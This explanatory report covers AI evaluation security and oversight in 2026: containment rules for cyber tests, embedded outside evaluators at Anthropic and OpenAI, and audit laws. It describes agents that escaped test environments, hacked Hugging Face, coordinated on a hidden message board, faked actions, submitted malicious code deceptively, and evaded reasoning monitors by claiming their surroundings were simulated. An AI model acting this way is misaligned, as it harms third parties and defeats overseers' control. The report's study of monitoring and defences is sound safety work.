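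The May attackers were more ambitious. METR received a tip that they seemed to want money and might be looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into revealing their passwords. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way into a database of unpublished results. The database was not supposed to contain anything sensitive, but it held some output from restricted models. The attackers tried this entry point but, as far as METR can tell, did not find the flaw that would have let them in. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. METR had already taken the service offline once during the attack and restored it without noticing the flaw.

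METR believes that nobody took sensitive information in either case, and calls both near-misses. The researcher whose server was open had no access to restricted models, so the thief got only a key for public ones. A key for a model without safeguards could have given the thief three weeks' use of a version that developers keep from the public.

METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public services from its internal systems. It also did a first scan of its own evaluations and found no sign that agents had hacked third parties.

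### New rules for containment

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. By 31 August it had resumed them, and it had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept a set of rules, published in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

- The test runs in a sealed environment without internet access, unless Anthropic and the evaluator agree on an exception. The only outside connection leads to the model, and the credentials for it stay outside the environment.
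- Before the evaluation, the model tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision, and the evaluator confirms that the task has a solution.
- The instructions state which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the permitted scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

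Anthropic wants evaluators to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than facts ("You do not have internet access"). If the isolation fails, the order still applies, but the statement of fact becomes false and gives the model a reason to think the real systems it finds are simulated.

Monitoring the model's reasoning is not enough. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the earlier incidents, those that read a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's argument that everything was simulated led them to the same conclusion. The monitors that can block actions during a test caught such behaviour reliably. Network traffic is also harder to dismiss with such an argument, and it alerted AISI.

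Anthropic conceded that it had overlooked evaluations in its earlier security work, especially those run by other organisations. In August, OpenAI promised to review isolation, credential handling, the conditions for stopping a test, and the rules for notifying others of an incident. AISI now requires a reason for every internet connection and is building monitoring that can block an action during a run. It published an update on these changes on 1 October and acknowledged that work remained.

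Irregular paused the affected evaluations and promised to recheck fictional names before each run, since people constantly register new web addresses. It also promised a paper on running cyber evaluations safely, which does not seem to have come out yet.

The ten voluntary practices that American agencies issued on 16 October address many of the same problems. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or security measures, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The definition includes implicit policies, which matters because none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. The agencies want operators to assume that AI agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They also ask operators to report incidents and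 near-misses to the government and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as possible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Google's decision to stay silent would have been hard to reconcile with that request.

### Fewer outside tests, or certified facilities?

These events could be used to argue for fewer outside tests. Each additional evaluator adds another place where a model runs without safeguards and another set of credentials that could be stolen. A developer that tests only in-house knows its own network and does not depend on a contractor's description of it.

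But in-house tests can fail in the same way. The Hugging Face break-in started in one of OpenAI's own evaluations. Anthropic found that models had used several faulty configurations in its internal test environments, although no outside system was harmed. Fewer outside tests would also have made existing problems harder to find, since Anthropic discovered its fourth incident only because it was preparing records for an outside investigator.

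Certification looks more promising, because an inspector could have checked for most of the failures by asking whether the machines were online, whether the task had a solution, and whether anyone was watching the traffic. But a certificate can go out of date quickly. METR's earlier security controls had contributed to a SOC 2 Type I certification, a common standard for companies that handle other people's data, but did not prevent a researcher from putting a key on a personal server. A useful scheme would have to check the environment before every evaluation, as Anthropic's rules require.

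It would also need good records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that clients should be able to find out, months later, whether their tests passed through a faulty configuration. With such records, Anthropic might have found the January incident in its first search.

Certification could make two existing problems worse. A few approved facilities would probably test most models, so a single mistake could affect many developers, as Irregular's did. Careful checks also take time, and Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours for its evaluations. Developers would have to allow more time before a release or accept fewer tests.

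The case for certification is strongest for tests in which a capable model attacks networks with its safeguards off. Reading a developer's safety report or interviewing its staff cannot accidentally compromise a company's systems, so reviewers who do this work need secure document handling more than a certified laboratory. If every outside assessor had to meet the standard for hacking tests, many small organisations would have to stop work that never posed this risk.

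## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

When a model breaks out of a hacking test, most of the evidence about why is in the developer's records. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outsiders study such records on their premises. These embedded evaluators work there for days or months, with access to internal systems and staff.

### Six days at OpenAI

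After agents in one of OpenAI's own cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three outsiders examine what had happened: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

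The investigators had seven questions to answer, including which models took part, how the agents worked together and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned repairs.

About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators received a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

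The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set might have missed behaviour nobody had thought to search for. After the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, including some from the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

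Three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. If each had two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, one transcript would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working full-time would need more than 20 years to read them all.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The agent that summarised the episode did not make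 clear that this was deceptive, and a second agent suggested that the first had been too harsh. METR did not catch its AI assistants lying, but could not rule it out.

The records were also open to doubt. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked actions, although all the fakes the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, the agents had gained control of a system that stored it. METR thought the agents were unlikely to have altered the board in any important way.

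METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. It also removed details of how it had trained one of the models. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the gaps METR had marked.

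The investigators also admitted that they knew their report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders after a serious incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They still stood by their conclusions.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to go further and find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would deal with the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months. The public learned a great deal from the six days at OpenAI about what the agents did, but much less about how OpenAI came to train models that would do it.

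From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research also each had a researcher at OpenAI to test how well the company monitored its own agents. The researchers could read internal code and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected safeguards in use. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers could not judge how much was missing.

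### The September pledges

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. His first step was to bring independent evaluators into the companies, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to follow Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said the evaluators would have "employee-like access", a phrase his critics later quoted back at him.

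The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary accord, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The Associated Press reported at the time that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro quotes OpenAI summarising its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could meet that commitment with a narrow test by an outside firm, so it is much weaker than what Altman promised.

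### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic employees may share information with them much as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

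The six evaluators are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic, Anthropic will generally try to share such details after an internal review if there is a strong enough reason. METR also keeps the team separate from the rest of its staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

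METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can demand redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed in advance. UA.News lists these categories as customer data, privileged information and architecture. METR is not supposed to see any of these, so the actual list is probably longer and may include details of training and computing power, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive. METR can publicly object to redactions it thinks are unjustified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

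METR has the highest of three tiers of access. An evaluator in the lowest tier investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An evaluator in the middle tier receives more information, can publish without approval, and has the same right as METR to challenge redactions.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and freedom to publish. Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, is due to work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, according to Infobae.

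Anthropic wants its evaluators to be experts, to have enough access, to be free to publish, and to be independent. By independent, it means that they hold no shares in the company and don't rely on it for money. SecureBio is not yet free to publish. Anthropic also chooses the evaluators itself, and CNA reports that experts have described this as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

### OpenAI's four assessors

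OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, the same week California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" of its AI systems. The announcement cited OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord. It did not mention Altman's pledge, according to thezvi, a newsletter critical of the company that quotes the terms at length.

Four organisations have signed agreements, each with its own task:

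- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and checking whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The two sides have also agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.
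- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It and OpenAI intend to follow this with about eight more weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training and help to find faults. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them.

Apollo's task is the most precisely defined. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt. OpenAI will provide training data, records of changes to the training, and behaviour that its monitors have flagged. Apollo can therefore check OpenAI's statements against records, which is an advance on 2025, when METR had to rely on OpenAI's account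 of how it had trained GPT-5.

OpenAI's terms for talking to staff are much stricter than Anthropic's. Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI first, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information (called "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently.

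Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer, used the same rule, and an engineer told an assessor that Tarn's monitoring had been switched off for two weeks in May. The assessor could report the gap if she found it in the monitoring logs. If Tarn had not given her those logs, she would have to ask the company for an attestation. If Tarn refused, she could write that it had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited her conclusions, but readers would not learn that the monitoring had been off.

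A reasonable argument for such a rule is that an engineer might be mistaken and a published rumour could do harm. But an assessor could also deal with that risk by asking a second employee or labelling the statement as unconfirmed.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

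| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six; no end date announced | Apollo: six for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | A separate, agreed task for each assessor |
| Systems and records | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, data, code and records; no internal Slack |
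| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, architecture | Apollo: whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Conversations with staff | Much as between colleagues | Apollo: employees approved in advance, others through OpenAI |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in fixed categories | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Response to redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
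| Payment | METR accepts none | METR accepts none; no terms known for the others |

OpenAI's offer is narrower in some ways, but it includes source code and model checkpoints for evaluations that need them, whereas Anthropic withholds its models' architecture. The main difference is that METR can investigate a problem across different parts of Anthropic, while each of OpenAI's assessors must stay within an agreed task.

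Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is publicly known to have rules on cooling-off periods for people who move between an evaluator and the developer. This matters most for Goodfire because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have declined. Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an audit, though it may be very useful to OpenAI.

### The three dismissed researchers

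In early October, between the September pledges and the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

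OpenAI replied that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI had also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared or did.

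Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI had good reason to enforce, or OpenAI may have used the rule to get rid of critics. Both could be true, because a company can enforce a rule selectively.

The effect on evaluators is the same whichever account is true. On 8 October the three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that the way the company had talked about the dismissals was making their former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, according to KJZZ. But without a clear rule on what she may tell an assessor, an employee who saw Korbak leave has good reason to say very little, even if OpenAI has approved the conversation.

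### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

All three dismissed researchers think OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise. Korbak called it "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised them.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that the assessors have very narrow tasks, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She told Boise State Public Radio that talking to employees helps outsiders find their blind spots. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams.

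OpenAI responds that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors access to the tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims.

The critics are right about the promise, because the assessors, unlike ordinary employees, cannot read internal messages or ask a colleague a question without telling the company first. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the one METR proposed in October, which was to establish the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do.

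The assessments still have some value. Nathan Calvin, another critic, called them reasonable collaborations, as long as they are a first step. If Apollo finds that OpenAI's training did reward subversion, that finding will matter even if Apollo was allowed to interview only a few people.

A finding that everything is in order would be worth less because, as thezvi observes, none of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Such a check is central to an audit under the strict definition that Brundage and colleagues proposed. All four assessments could go well even if a manager had overruled the safety team before a launch.

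### Can six people audit a laboratory?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs supports the arrangement between Anthropic and METR, but he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal reviews, training records and test results. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, a comparison it admits is imperfect. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, whose work draws on decades of experience.

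The Hugging Face investigation supports Krell's argument. A single incident produced more records than three people could read, and the AI assistants they used made mistakes that took some time to notice. A laboratory produces far more records in an ordinary month.

Random sampling can miss rare events. The investigators' 100 random messages were enough to show that their data included most of the relevant agents. But if one transcript in 10,000 contained sabotage, an evaluator who read 1,000 at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding none (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90).

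An employee who remembers a strange result can tell an evaluator where to look, so limits on staff interviews especially hinder a small team. Six people who can talk to anyone on staff may find more than a much larger group that has to guess which records to request.

Few organisations can supply even six such people. METR is small and now has to cover both companies while keeping its Anthropic team separate from its other staff. Donations fund it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It used $400,000 of credits in the Hugging Face investigation, which suggests how expensive such work would be without the companies' help. An evaluator that covered these costs itself would need much larger donations or another source of income, such as the levies and public funds that some reformers propose.

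### Trade secrets and the first reports

Both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report that CNA carried. They feared that a report might reveal trade secrets. Anthropic also worries that some safety information would help malicious users.

These concerns are hard to set aside because the same fact can be both a secret and evidence. Details of how Tarn rewards its model during training might help a competitor build a better one, but they might also reveal that Tarn had accidentally taught the model to hide its mistakes. An evaluator who leaves them out protects Tarn's business, but her readers have to trust her conclusion without seeing the evidence.

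METR faced this problem in a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study began before the October arrangement and was separate from it. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI.

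Deep access improved METR's estimate of the speed-up. The estimate was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had reported when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR could include models that were not yet public. METR could also discount weak evidence, such as informal Slack polls in which some Anthropic employees put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. It gave these answers very little weight because people had not thought hard about them and because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster.

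Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it would like. Its researchers were also unsure how to interpret some of the evidence, so another expert who saw the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

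Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. The safety argument is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell how many of the redactions it explains, especially as Anthropic was preparing to go public that month.

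Anthropic did let METR publish unwelcome conclusions. On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An evaluator's formal rights can be a poor guide to how much it can publish, because a company may want to redact more when the evaluator has seen more. In October METR had reviewed another chapter of the same risk report, on misaligned behaviour, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic removed nothing. But the reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal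 version of the report and had far less to reveal than the team that studied the speed-up.

One remedy would be to let someone else see the redacted evidence. Brundage and colleagues, for example, would sometimes give regulators the full report. A second evaluator, bound by the same secrecy, could also check whether the evidence supports the published conclusion. The public would still have to trust those who had seen the evidence, but would no longer have to rely on a single organisation that depends on the company for access.

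The embedded teams that the companies announced in October and November do not seem to have published any reports yet. If Apollo's four months began with OpenAI's announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027.

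## Audits required by law in the United States and the European Union

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their embedded evaluators and negotiated the terms with them, but a law can take some of those choices away from the developer. By the end of 2026, three American states had laws on frontier AI safety, but only Illinois's law required outside audits. The European Union relies partly on a voluntary code that calls for outside tests of new models, with broad exceptions. The European Commission also has the power to examine models itself.

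| Law or code | Who needs an outside check | What the outsider checks | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the law, including the company's own safety framework | Every year from 2028 | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Risks of an AI system, if a client asks | No set time | The state's criteria for approving auditors |
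| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | Controls needed to comply with state law | No set time; registration from 2029 | The register of auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No audit | No audit | The developer's own disclosures |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The model's dangerous abilities and tendencies | Before release, with exceptions | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |

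### A yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in July 2026. It resembles the earlier laws in California and New York but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from developers' own disclosures to independent verification.

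The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning.

Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover public releases, internal use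 and the protection of unreleased weights.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with these duties, but the company sets its own thresholds for what counts as dangerous. If Tarn, the imaginary developer, set its threshold for biological risk far too high, an auditor could truthfully report that Tarn had followed its framework. The law does require the framework to describe how Tarn incorporates recognised standards and best practice, which gives the auditor some basis for criticism.

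The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

The law also entitles the auditor to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have had to negotiate for such access. But the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who cannot copy Tarn's logs may have trouble searching them by computer, and the Hugging Face investigation showed that such logs quickly become too long to read.

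The audit report must explain the auditor's methods, describe any material deviation from the law, assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, but the law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish it. The company decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

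State officials might see no more of the report than the public does. The law gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access to the report "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted reports they hold from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some full reports. The law does not say how they would do so.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for violations such as a missed audit, with penalties of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The emergency management agency can itself fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or correct its yearly disclosure statement, which identifies the company and its main owners. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at the second of their four AI Assurance Levels would cost $1 million or more, so a company that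 skipped its first audit might pay no more in penalties than it saved. A critical audit report cannot stop a release, but it could help the attorney general prove that a company had broken its own framework, which is also a violation.

The main arguments against compulsory audits, the lack of standards and the cost to smaller businesses, predate the Illinois law. The US agency NTIA acknowledged both in *Required Evaluations* (2024) but thought the costs were manageable. The law's revenue threshold exempts small companies. The lack of standards is a bigger problem, because the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and few exist for frontier AI. The audit requirement takes effect a year after most of the law, which gives the field about a year and a half to develop expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois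 Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

### Why a yearly audit is not a test before release

Suppose Tarn releases Tarn 5 in February 2028, Tarn 6 in June and Tarn 7 in November, and its auditor works from July to September. The auditor could check the records for the first two models against Tarn's framework and find that managers had launched Tarn 5 before the biology team finished its tests. By then customers would have been using Tarn 5 for months. No outsider would have to look at Tarn 7 until the next audit, perhaps eight to ten months after its release. This release schedule is realistic, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the last four months of 2026.

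The auditor might also never test any of the three models, because the law requires an audit of compliance and leaves the methods to professional standards. An evaluator who received Tarn 7 in October could find that it helps novices make a pathogen, even if Tarn's paperwork was in order, but probably wouldn't learn that managers had overruled the biology team in February. A yearly audit and a test before each release therefore reveal different failures.

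Illinois requires the developer to write a report for each new or substantially modified model, no later than the model's release. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". If no outside evaluators were involved, the developer can state that in the report and still release the model.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries give officials some information about models that the public cannot use yet, although the information comes from the company itself.

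### California and New York stop short of a duty

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organisations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical staff, independence and how they manage conflicts of interest, and create procedures for suspending them. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody needs such an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California.

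The first version of the bill would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify models. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. This could have encouraged developers to seek the most lenient certifier, much as banks before 2008 could take their loans to a more compliant rating agency. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it.

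Legislators also dropped a plan for a state commission on AI standards. One version would have covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final definition of an audit covers only the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

California's AB 1405 regulates people who sell AI audits. From 2029, only auditors on a public register may offer or conduct them, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. The auditor must give the client a report that describes what the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in its access, but the law does not require anyone to publish the report.

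The rules on changing jobs only partly address conflicts of interest. A person who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit while working for the developer cannot audit it within 12 months of leaving. But an auditor may take a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends, provided the two did not negotiate during the audit. An auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody has mentioned one. An earlier draft would have made the auditor wait a year.

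Licensed accountants can satisfy the law's rules on reporting and independence by following their own profession's standards. This should make experienced auditors available sooner, although auditing company accounts does not prepare them to judge a test of biological risk. In 2025 the state agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

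New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's frontier AI law, reduced its penalties and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Neither state's law kept the requirement for outside audits that supporters had wanted, as MultiState notes.

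Illinois will let a developer comply with its law by following a federal one, but only if the federal rules on independent audits and incident reporting are substantially equivalent or stricter. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have to meet this condition to replace the Illinois audit, unless Congress overrode the state law directly.

### The European rule for each model

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" and to reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which was published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that do not sign must show in another way that they comply.

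Signatories to the Code promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. These risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The evaluations are part of the risk assessment that a developer completes before putting the model on the European market, whereas a yearly audit may come after release. Signatories also agree to give evaluators adequate access, information and time.

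The Code allows two exceptions. A developer does not need an outside evaluator for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier one. It also does not need one if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. A full outside evaluation of every small update would take up scarce specialists' time, and a strict rule could block a harmless model because no expert was free. But the developer makes the first judgement in each case. Tarn could compare Tarn 6 with Tarn 5, decide the new model was no more dangerous and skip the outside test that might have shown otherwise. The second exception also weakens the incentive to train more evaluators, because a shortage does not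 delay a release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it complies with the Code, is vaguer than the Code about outside evaluation. OpenAI says it "may" seek input from external experts and that this "may" include independent evaluators. This wording does not release OpenAI from the Code, and the company has used outside evaluators for several major models, but the framework does not specify which future models OpenAI will submit for outside testing.

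The developer sends its safety report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office. The report should include any available reports from outside evaluators or explain why there were none. The Commission can therefore question a doubtful exception, even though the public may see only a summary.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself, either when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies with the law or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, which the British and American institutes cannot do. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,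 whichever is higher.

A developer can put a model on the market without waiting for the Commission to examine it under this power, and the Commission has to choose which models are worth examining.

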